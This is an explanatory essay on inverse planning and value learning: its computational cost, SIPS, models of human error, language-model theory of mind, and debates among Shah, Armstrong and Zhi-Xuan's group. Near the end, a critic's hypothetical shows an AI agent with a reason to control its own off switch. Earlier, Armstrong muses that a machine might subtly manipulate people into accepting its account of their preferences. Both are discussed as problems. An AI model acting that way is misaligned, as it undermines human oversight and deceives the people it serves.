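An observer that doesn't know which bias a person has must consider several possibilities, and each one takes computing time to check. Inverse planning does this with one loop inside another. The outer loop goes through candidate people, each with their own preferences, beliefs and biases. For each candidate, the inner loop solves a planning problem to find out what such a person would do, which the observer must know to calculate how probable the observed actions are. The project of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman may therefore have stalled because it needed too much computation, and not because the idea was wrong. If so, faster methods should have revived it.

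Their model describes a person by initial beliefs, utilities, type, impatience and noise. If each of these five were a single number with ten possible values, there would be 100,000 candidates. Checking them all would take the observer about 17 minutes at a hundredth of a second per planning problem, or about 28 hours at one second each. But the utilities alone require several numbers. A cafe, a noodle shop and a chain of donut shops, each with one reward on arrival and another afterwards, have six utilities. Ten values for each make a million combinations, not counting beliefs or biases.

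The inner loop also needs more computation as the model becomes more realistic. The maze in Baker and colleagues' 2009 experiments had 153 squares, and the alien had up to nine moves in each. One round of value iteration therefore calculates at most 1,377 action values, and 25 rounds calculate about 34,000. Repeating this for 100,000 candidates means calculating 3.4 billion values, which would perhaps take an ordinary computer a minute.

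Hyperbolic discounting multiplies this work. With a constant discount factor, a move from a given square has the same value whenever the person makes it. With hyperbolic discounting, its value also depends on the delay, so a walk of up to 20 steps needs about 20 times as many values. Partial observability multiplies the work again. Suppose the person doesn't know which of three restaurants are open but can find out for certain by looking. Each restaurant is then unseen, seen open or seen closed, which makes 3³, or 27, states of knowledge for every square. Together, the two changes turn a one-minute computation into one of about nine hours. If the person can only guess from a light in the window, every glance may produce a new belief, and the number of beliefs has no fixed limit.

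Reasoning about other people adds further loops to the computation. Someone who wants to help a friend has to predict the friend's plan, so the helper's planning problem includes the friend's planning problem. The computing time rises from nine hours to ninety if the friend might have any of ten goals, and to nine hundred if the friend is also trying to work out which of ten goals the helper has.

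### What the usual shortcuts give up

Evans and colleagues enumerated the candidates and used dynamic programming, which stores the solution to each smaller problem to avoid solving it again. This gives an exact answer for the chosen grid of values, but it is practical only for a few parameters and a small world.

Ramachandran and Amir sampled reward functions instead, using a random walk. At each step, their algorithm tries a slightly different reward function and updates the old plan if it is no longer optimal. The walk tends to move towards reward functions that explain the behaviour better, so it spends most of its time on plausible candidates. But it may need thousands of steps, many of which require new planning, and it can miss explanations that are very different from its starting point. For example, a walk that starts near "likes donuts" might never reach "prefers the cafe but gives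 in to temptation".

Maximum-entropy IRL requires solving far fewer planning problems. It compares how often the demonstrator visits each kind of place with how often the model would, adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference, and repeats. Each adjustment takes one round of planning, so a few hundred rounds may be enough. In its standard form, however, it returns a single reward function without showing which others would fit. It also depends on one particular formula for noise, which does not account for a bias such as temptation.

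Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the planner, or to guess the person's goals directly. Most of the computation then happens during training, and each later inference is quick. However, this approach is less accurate. For example, the network of Shah and colleagues lost about ten percentage points with optimal demonstrators.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, reduced the cost by changing the assumption about the person. Value iteration works out the best action for every possible situation before the agent moves. People more often think a few steps ahead, act, and then think again, and an observer who models them in this way has to simulate only those few steps. In the model, an agent that needs a plan does the following:

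1. It draws a search budget, the number of states it will examine. Very small and very large budgets are unlikely.
2. It searches forward from its present state. Each state s has an estimated total cost f(s), which is the cost of reaching s plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal. The agent examines s next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ).
3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the path to the last state it examined.
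4. It follows this path to the end, or until something unexpected happens, and then plans again.

The parameter γ sets how random the search is. At γ = 0.1, the value used in the main tests, the agent is about 22,000 times as likely to examine a state with an estimated cost of 10 as one with a cost of 11. At γ = 0.5, it is only about seven times as likely. The search budgets in the main tests average 38 states, while one of the puzzles has about 100,000.

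The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of "particles", each of which is a guess about the person's goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the person acts, the algorithm gives more weight to particles whose plans predicted the action. It runs a new search only for particles whose plans have run out or gone wrong, so most steps require little planning. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm can copy them and drop the others. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped, or revise a plan from the point where it stopped matching what the person did.

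Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL in four domains. In Taxi, a driver delivers a passenger. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent crosses a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker attacks a set of servers. Standard value iteration often failed to converge in the larger domains even after a million iterations, so the researchers used a version of Bayesian IRL that sampled the states instead. They also tested an "oracle" version, which they gave the agent's complete path in advance and which concentrated on the states along it. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

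| Domain | Possible states | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

In the three large domains, SIPS was between 15 and 180 times as fast as ordinary Bayesian IRL, a large saving but less than the paper's "several orders of magnitude". With three possible gems and twenty possible attacks, the 33% and 5% accuracies are no better than guessing. In Taxi, which has only 125 states to plan for, Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate.

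The oracle version uses the same Boltzmann model as ordinary Bayesian IRL but avoids most of the planning, so it is the most useful comparison for separating the effect of limited computation from that of a wrong model of the agent. Late in the path, it beat SIPS in every domain. Much of the failure of Bayesian IRL in the large domains therefore came from the computation it required, not from its model of the agent. The model still mattered early in the path. After a quarter of the path in Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS ranked the true gem first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the oracle version.

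The suboptimal paths in these tests came from the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes, which gave it an advantage, so the researchers also tested it on paths by five people. It ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words, so it can cope with planners it doesn't describe exactly. Its lowest score was 43%, in Block Words, on simulated agents that estimated distance much more crudely.

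### Reading failed plans

A planner with a limited search makes mistakes that people recognise. Suppose someone with one key wants a red gem behind two locked doors. They open the first door and get stuck at the second, with the remaining keys out of reach. A Boltzmann agent with the same goal would almost never open the first door, because it computes the consequences of every move. A planner that stopped searching before it reached the second door might well do so.

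The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the same act. Suppose an observer initially thinks the person is equally likely to want the red gem or a yellow one, and that someone who wants the yellow gem would open the door with probability 0.05. If the observer assumes a short-sighted planner, who would open the door with probability 0.5 when seeking the red gem, then seeing it opened raises the probability of red to 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann agent, who would open it with probability 0.01 when seeking the red gem, the probability of red falls to 0.01/0.06, or 0.17, so the observer takes the failure as evidence that the person did not want the red gem.

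Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this case on people in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They extended the planner to allow three kinds of mistake: not planning far enough ahead, carrying out an unintended action, and briefly confusing the goal with a similar one, as when someone misspells a word. Eighteen people watched 16 paths through the gem puzzle. When the agent wasted its key, they recognised at once that it wanted the red gem, even though they knew it could no longer reach it. The extended model also inferred the red gem, while the Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

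In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", they thought it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the paths, the extended model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second.

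The extra detail did not help with every kind of mistake. For false steps in the gem puzzle, the Boltzmann model matched people slightly better. It also did well on short-sighted plans in Block Words, probably because the agent corrected them within a move or two, so they looked like random slips. A richer planner is most useful when a mistake is long-lasting or irreversible, which is also when a person most needs help.

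Zhi-Xuan and colleagues were working towards value alignment, and wanted machines that would not take people's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it. But their method, SIPS, simulates only one kind of human error with little computation, the kind that comes from a limited search. A smoker who wants to quit can foresee the next cigarette, so a limited search doesn't explain why he lights it. An observer would have to add temptation to the planner, along with the extra calculations for delay. SIPS also infers a person's final goal from a short list, whereas people have a wide variety of goals and pursue many of them only as a means to other goals.

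### Language models in the observer's role

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models for parts of inverse planning that people used to do by hand, such as suggesting hypotheses. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had GPT-4o list 20 possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each one. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each preference. In their main example, someone passes up a Chinese and a Mexican restaurant to look at a Japanese one, finds it closed and returns to the Chinese. The natural conclusion is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined system gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step.

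*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the language model to choose what the agent model contains. The system starts with the fewest mental states that might be enough to answer the question and adds others, such as a belief or a goal, if the answer remains too uncertain. In one story, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. At first the system gives even odds on whether she thinks the roses are still fresh. It then adds her goal and the fact that she is arranging the roses in a bouquet, which suggests that she thinks they are. Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses. A version that always used a full POMDP needed much more computation and did worse on questions that didn't need one.

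On one of these benchmarks, MMToM-QA, a system answers questions about what a person searching a simulated apartment believes and wants. GPT-4o alone scored 44.0% and AutoToM 75.5%. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) replaced the planner with language models of up to 405 billion parameters and reached 81.3%. They reported human accuracy of 93.0%. They trained only a small model on the task. If training doubles the probability that the small model gives to an action, the system also doubles the large model's probability for it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) exceeded the human score, reaching 95.0% while still using GPT-4o. Their system keeps a separate record of what each character could have seen or heard. In a test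 where objects moved while a character was away, this record raised accuracy about the character's beliefs from 22% to 99%.

These systems replace the planner with a language model's estimates, while others keep a real planner and have the language model write its inputs. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate a scene and its rules into a planning problem, which an extension of SIPS used to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its actions. On the food-truck scenes of Baker and colleagues, the full system's inferences correlated with people's at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model that newer ones have since overtaken, reached 0.52 and 0.45. When Gemini wrote the same planning problem but had to infer the beliefs and desires itself, the correlations fell to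 0.03 and 0.19. This is good evidence that the small language model's success depended mostly on explicit planning. It is weaker evidence about large models, because o3 did about as well as the full system on most versions of a key-and-gem puzzle.

Planning for a physical robot still takes a lot of computation. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, have a vision-language model write short programs that might describe what a demonstrator intended, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would have been under each program. The researchers call the exact calculation intractable, because each program requires solving many long planning problems with continuous movements, so they use a faster approximation. Their method raised the success rate in new scenes by 34 percentage points after one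 demonstration and 28 after three, compared with vision-language models that planned without this scoring.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use the planner only during training. A language model watches some behaviour and proposes several mental states m, with a probability q for each. It then receives the reward

Σ q × log[P(actions | m) × P(m)] − Σ q × log q

In the researchers' gridworld, a planner computes P(actions | m). Suppose two goals are equally likely beforehand, and the actions have a probability of 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second. The reward is −3.22 whether the model assigns all the probability to the first goal or 0.5 to each. It reaches its maximum of −3.00 when the model assigns 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second, as Bayes' rule does. Training on this reward therefore leads the model towards Bayesian inference without using the right goals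 as labels. After training, the model answers in a single pass, and the researchers found it both faster and more accurate than methods that reason through a model each time.

### Language models' own assumptions about people

These systems make inverse planning more general and reduce the computation it needs, but they have done little for the study of bias. They all model ignorance and false beliefs. The systems of Ying and colleagues and of Zandonati and colleagues also model Boltzmann noise, and AutoToM builds on models of rational agents. None of them has a term for temptation or impatience. When a language model estimates how likely an action is, its estimate could still reflect such weaknesses without explicit instructions, since it was trained on many descriptions of people who gave in to them.

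In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models predict that people will err. They used nearly 10,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice that had the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o predicted less rational behaviour for monkeys, and those predictions were closer to what the humans had chosen.

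Liu and colleagues also showed the models 47 choices between sets of sweets and asked which choices indicated the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. It had apparently learned how people interpret each other, and people also assume that others are more rational than they are. A value-learning system that relies on such a model will agree with human observers, and so pass the test that most studies of inverse planning use, but it will misjudge how people actually choose.

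Later studies of language models' own decisions have mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default, and *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes language models as consistent and rational but unlike people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. None of these studies tested the models' predictions about people, so they don't show whether newer models still overestimate human rationality. Training can probably fix that problem, since language models trained on records of human choices, such as Centaur, predict those choices much better. Better predictions would still not solve Christiano's problem of telling which choices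 are mistakes.

### Cost and doubt after 2016

The amount of computation required probably explains why the early work stayed small. Evans and colleagues had to use simulated neighbourhoods with a handful of parameters, and never published the tests on real-world data promised in the grant. A faster method might have produced results that persuaded others to join them.

The computation required is a poor explanation for what happened later. SIPS removed much of it for one kind of planner in 2020, and by 2025 language models could write the planning problems too. Researchers used these advances to build better assistants and robots and to score higher on benchmarks, but did not return to the question of what people value apart from their biases. Even in 2016, when Evans and Stuhlmüller began to predict people's considered judgments, they were avoiding the need for a detailed model of bias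 as well as the computation needed to simulate one.

The main doubts about the goal also don't depend on how much computing a planner needs. Christiano, and Armstrong and Mindermann, had already assumed an observer with unlimited computing power or complete knowledge of a person's behaviour, so a faster planner would not answer their objections. Shah said he had changed his mind about why a machine would need a complete utility function, and did not give slow planners as a reason. This evidence is circumstantial, since people rarely publish their reasons for leaving a subject, but it suggests that more of them left because of doubts about the goal than because of slow planners.

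## The verdict of 2018 and 2019 on ambitious value learning, and how it has held up

Shah set out the doubts about ambitious value learning most fully in *Value Learning*, a series of essays published between October 2018 and February 2019. He wrote much of it and included earlier essays by others, including Christiano's on easy goal inference and Steinhardt and Evans's on misspecification. The series first argues that inferring a utility function that is safe to maximise would be very hard, then considers whether doing so is necessary. A Cambridge reading group took up the series in February 2019. Its announcement, *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), called the approach the "traditional" agenda of AI safety research and almost the only solution for people who expect an AI to pursue long-term goals.

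### Why a utility function seemed necessary

The traditional argument starts from the claim that people should be unable to exploit a system much more intelligent than they are, because it could find and repair any weakness they could. The agent with three rankings described earlier, which prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, has such a weakness. If it holds Z, someone can charge it a penny to swap Z for Y, another to swap Y for X, and a third to swap X for Z, which leaves it with Z again and three pennies poorer.

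Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. A superintelligent system would therefore have to look like a maximiser, and its designers could influence only which function it maximised. Even a small error in that function can lead to catastrophe when the system optimises it hard. Human values also seem too complicated to write down, so the natural plan was to learn them from data.

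To give this plan its best chance, Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited computing power and data. Researchers may even put a person into any simulated world, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. The aim at this stage is only to define the right behaviour, so even a hopelessly impractical definition would count. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies, because no amount of behavioural data can separate values from mistakes.

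A commenter raised another problem with the simulations. People who had lived different lives would have different values, so their behaviour would not fit one consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories. But he agreed that even then, someone who heard one convincing moral argument and not another might end up with different goals. He wrote that if different experiences do give a person different values, the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

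### Possible rescues

In November 2018, Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* listed the approaches that still offered some hope. Most of them add an assumption about human error. Researchers could write the assumption down, as Evans and colleagues did, or learn part of it, as Shah was then trying to do, and hope that the result would be good enough. They could also build in assumptions that people seem to share, such as that regret is bad.

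Shah was optimistic about requiring that what people say and what they do mostly agree, with rules for cases where they conflict. He knew of no work on such conflicts at the time. He later worked on the problem with Krasheninnikov and van Hoof, as described earlier.

Another approach is to assume that the utility function will be slightly wrong and optimise it less. A quantilizer ranks the available plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent. In the earlier case of 1,000 plans, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% picks the disastrous plan once in a hundred times. That is much safer than always picking it, but still ten times as risky as choosing at random from all 1,000. The quantilizer also usually misses the best of the good plans.

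Shah did not think that uncertainty about the utility function would fix ambitious value learning. Once a machine has learned all it can, it maximises the average of the utility functions that remain possible, and that average is itself a single function that may be wrong.

One commenter wanted to start with psychology instead, finding out what values are and how the brain represents them before deriving utility functions. The commenter doubted that a utility function could describe how values change when people come to see the world differently, and compared values to law. A rule that landowners also own the air above their land, for example, raised few questions before there were aeroplanes. People then had to decide what they had cared about in the old rule, and they could not work that out from the rule itself. A machine will probably understand the world differently from us, so it would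 face such questions constantly. Shah accepted starting with psychology as a direction for research. Better cognitive science would show how people revise their values, which the other rescues leave out, though someone would still have to decide which revisions are improvements.

In the discussion, Shah also wondered why people infer each other's goals so well when the impossibility theorem seems to forbid it. One commenter answered that people simulate each other using their own, very similar brains, which works like a strong prior. The commenter noted in support that people have more trouble reading those whose brains work unusually.

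### The faulty premise

The second half of Shah's argument concerns the claim that a superintelligent system must maximise a utility function. He compares such a system to a calculator, which would have looked intelligent to anyone who lived before calculators. Describing the calculator as an agent that wants to give correct answers works only in ordinary circumstances, because the description implies that it will still answer 8 when someone has hit it with a hammer and typed 5 + 3.

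Some utility function always fits everything a machine does, even if it does nothing, so we learn nothing about the machine by finding one. For example, the function could give 1 to exactly the machine's sequence of actions and 0 to every other. Even the agent that pays pennies to swap X, Y and Z might enjoy swapping. One reader compared this to peekaboo, in which a person keeps exchanging covered eyes for uncovered ones and back again. Another pointed out that AlphaZero, a chess program that no human can beat, would be easy to exploit if its opponent were secretly playing to have more pawns after twenty moves. Whether an agent is exploitable therefore depends on what we assume it wants.

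Shah expected people to build systems that pursue goals, and thought the classic worries would apply to a system that actually maximised a simple utility function. He therefore did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe. But he thought such goals would come from the designers' choices rather than from mathematics, so designers could choose differently. He labelled his strong claims as impressions rather than beliefs, and guessed that many researchers would disagree.

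Some readers objected. One had always assumed that people *could* build an AI without goals, but worried that others would have an incentive to build one with goals anyway. Another expected a sufficiently capable system to develop goals because they are useful for almost any task. Shah had disputed a claim about what must happen, so his argument does not apply to these objections, which are about what will happen in practice.

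He suggested several alternatives, which a travel assistant can illustrate:

- **Narrow value learning.** The assistant learns what its user wants in one domain, such as aisle seats and short connections, and doesn't try to learn what the user wants from life.
- **Norms.** It learns what people may and may not do, such as spending someone's money without asking, and stays within those limits while it works.
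- **Corrigibility.** It tries to do what its user wants, and accepts correction when it has misunderstood.
- **Separate services.** One program searches for flights, another pays and a third checks the bill, so that each limits the damage the others can do.

Ambitious value learning differs from all of these because the machine could learn a function once and then optimise it indefinitely. Shah argued that any system needs continuing information about people if it is to produce good results over the long term. He also concluded from the impossibility theorem that anyone who proposes a method of alignment should state what it assumes about people's mistakes, since every AI system that learns from people must interpret their feedback somehow.

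### Armstrong's dissent

Armstrong, who had helped prove the impossibility theorem, reached the opposite conclusion about what to do next. In 2019 he published a research agenda for constructing a utility function from one person's preferences. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes this agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions.

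Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences are in people's mental models. Someone who avoids an alley for fear of a mugging compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. Because it belongs to the person's thinking and not only to their behaviour, the theorem no longer rules out finding it. He acknowledges that researchers choose to count such comparisons as preferences, and that no fact requires them to. To collect enough partial preferences, a machine would ask short hypothetical questions, since a long conversation might create new ones.

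The machine would then extend the partial preferences to new situations, give each a weight and add them up. Preferences about preferences adjust the weights. Suppose Fred's desire for a cigarette has a weight of 3 and his desire to be healthy a weight of 2, so on balance he favours smoking. He also wishes he didn't want cigarettes. If that wish halves the weight of his desire to smoke, health outweighs smoking by 2 to 1.5. If it removes only a quarter, smoking still outweighs health, by 2.25 to 2. Nothing in Fred's head obviously settles which rule is right. Armstrong acknowledged that the procedure leaves many such choices open, and hoped they wouldn't matter much as long as every version avoided disaster.

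The procedure would correct a person's false beliefs but not their bad character, so a cruel person's utility function would still favour cruelty. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect the relationship to bring them happiness and respect, the machine would count happiness and respect as the preferences and steer them towards somebody else.

Armstrong's best argument against the narrower alternatives is that they rely on human judgment, which works only in situations people understand. As AI systems become more powerful, people will face situations they have never been in, and they may not notice when their judgment stops being reliable. He also argued that corrigibility and similar methods need at least a simplified account of what people prefer. For example, to avoid manipulating people, a machine has to know which ways of changing their minds are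 acceptable.

One critic asked how a machine could extend a preference for happy conscious experience to every possible physical system, when nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that ordinary machine learning could not yet do this. He also raised the problem that people tend to reject any account of their true preferences that a machine presents to them. He wondered whether the machine might subtly manipulate them into accepting it, and a reader replied that people who found out would trust the machine less.

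The deepest disagreement was about whether anyone needs to define preferences. A critic argued that a superintelligent system would know what people want even if its designers had never thought about the question, so they needed to work only on its motivation. Armstrong answered that one can define what people say they want, or what they would agree to on reflection, but that "what humans want" is not a fact about the world without further assumptions. The finding that GPT-4o judges other people's preferences much as human onlookers do gives the critic some support, but the model also makes the same mistakes as they do about how rational people are.

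Interest in the larger ambition continued. A later agenda, *New year, new research agenda post*, aims to model people the way they would want to be modelled, which its author considers mostly parallel to ambitious value learning.

### Shah's view in December 2020

Two years after the series began, Shah told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He would not bet that his experiment on learning biases would matter for aligning very advanced AI. He still thought machines would have to infer preferences and allow for human bias at some point, but he now thought it less important to learn systematic biases in particular.

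In the interview, Shah imagined asking an AI to design a city. It reads about urban planning, studies what earlier planners did, surveys the future residents and checks its plans with the person who asked for the design. When that person objects, it explains why it had expected them to like the plan, then changes the plan. Filan suggested that perhaps a fifth of this consisted of watching people and inferring what they were trying to do. Shah said he had imagined much less.

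Filan would have preferred to aim at a defined task, such as building a city, because people can check whether a city got built more easily than whether their lives have improved. Shah thought that most of the safety would come from the machine trying to help, whatever the task. He considered assistance games a good formal model of this. In these games, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, so the machine has reason to watch the person, ask when unsure, and put off questions until the answers matter.

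He had also become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann rule. He said that a useful model of human choice must give every action a reasonable probability and make better actions more likely than worse ones, and that the Boltzmann rule is a sensible way to do both. Skalse and Abate's later proof that the rule tolerates many errors supports him. Shah agreed that the rule fails for systematic mistakes. If an observer knows that people wear seat belts and eat a lot of cake, and assumes they are perfectly rational, it might conclude that they object to violent accidents but don't mind dying of diseases caused by eating cake.

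### What preference-based training still assumes

Most preference-based training of language models still uses the Boltzmann rule for two options. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one in 70% of comparisons. With β = 1, the fitted reward is 0.85 higher for the wrong answer, and further comparisons make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. Direct preference optimisation doesn't train a separate reward model, but its standard form derives its training target from the same rule.

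Developers do limit the damage in one way that resembles Shah's mild optimisation. In InstructGPT and many later systems, training penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The model therefore optimises the learned reward less thoroughly, which helps when that reward is wrong, but the penalty contains no information about how raters err.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. These percentages probably exaggerate how uniform the field is, because the review found its papers by searching for work that cited four well-known ones, all of which concern training on human preferences or closely related methods. The people assessing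 the papers also agreed only moderately on some questions, including whether a paper defines value (75% agreement). The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026), at the Technical University of Munich, reports that most widely deployed systems are built on the assumption that matching preferences means matching values. It takes this claim from a 2024 paper, so its report is not independent evidence of present practice.

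The survey also shows that developers have mostly given up on ambitious value learning. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mainly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Burns and colleagues see "no need to solve human values" before making a superhuman research model safe enough to avoid catastrophe. This is close to Shah's verdict, though developers may have reached it simply because comparisons of answers were easy to collect.

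Another result in the survey complicates his second point. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have fairly coherent values, which fit utility theory more closely as the models become more capable. Smart and colleagues find this unsurprising in systems trained with methods that assume rational choice. Shah's claim still holds, because he said goals would come from how people build AI. But if ordinary training tends to produce something like a utility function, developers still face the question of which one it is, even if they never write one down.

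### Beyond preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough recent criticism of rational-choice models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share the earlier critics' doubts about listing biases, and about learning them without some limit on what errors are possible. They propose resource rationality as that limit, which means assuming that people make good use of limited time and computing power, and that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Habits, for instance, reduce the need for planning. They suggest that this assumption may avoid the impossibility result, since it treats people as reasonable but still allows for mistakes.

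Like the evolutionary prior, resource rationality excludes the Fred who always picks the worst action but not the one who enjoys smoking at home. To reach the usual conclusion, an observer has to add the assumption that decisions count for more when people have thought about them longer, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend. This is a judgment about which of Fred's choices express his values, though most people would accept it. Resource rationality can therefore reduce the number of normative assumptions an observer needs, but the observer still needs at least one.

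Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that a model of a person should go beyond preferences to the values behind them. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may find neither option better, without regarding them as equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The paper proposes a three-stage model in which a person judges the options by separate values such as freedom and security, weighs those values against each other as far as they can, and then decides. Choices alone may reveal too little about the first two stages, so the paper suggests that language models could help by supplying the meaning of words like "helpful" and "honest".

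Critics have mostly attacked a different claim in the paper, that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. The standard objection is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. The emigrant might trade the secure country plus $1,000 for the democratic one, then trade that for the secure country alone. The paper's reply is that people can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down.

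One critic doubted that such gaps would make an AI safe. The critic's example was an agent that has no preference between running and being shut down, and that learns in advance whether a run will go well, which happens 90% of the time. By default it shuts itself down half the time, which gives 45% good runs, 5% bad runs and 50% shutdowns. If it shuts down before every bad run and before 44% of the good ones, it gets 50% good runs and 50% shutdowns, so it has a reason to control its own off switch. Zhi-Xuan replied that Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who made the proposal, had acknowledged this limitation. The critic found the paper's other arguments strong, so the dispute was about machines and did not affect the criticism of rational-choice models of people.

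Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and that a general assistant should instead follow standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake has agreed on. Their position is close to Shah's narrow value learning and norms, although they start from the nature of values and he started from the difficulty of inferring them.

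### Written statements of values

AI companies now write down part of what earlier researchers hoped to infer. Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should behave, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. In the original version of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. It then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and a second model learns a reward from those comparisons.

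A document of this kind has advantages over a utility function inferred from behaviour because people can read it, argue about it and change it. This provides some of the continuing feedback that Shah wanted.

Like any other instruction, it still relies on a mistake model, and the machine has to interpret it in situations its writers never considered, as Alice's robot did when it encountered lava. The final step of the original method also still uses the Boltzmann rule, but to model the errors of a machine judge instead of a human rater. If the judge consistently misinterprets a principle, the reward model learns that misinterpretation.

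The documents resemble the role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, except that companies write them and the other people affected have mostly not agreed to them. Governments may still rely on the resulting models. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI was aligned with human values, a claim that nobody had independently evaluated.
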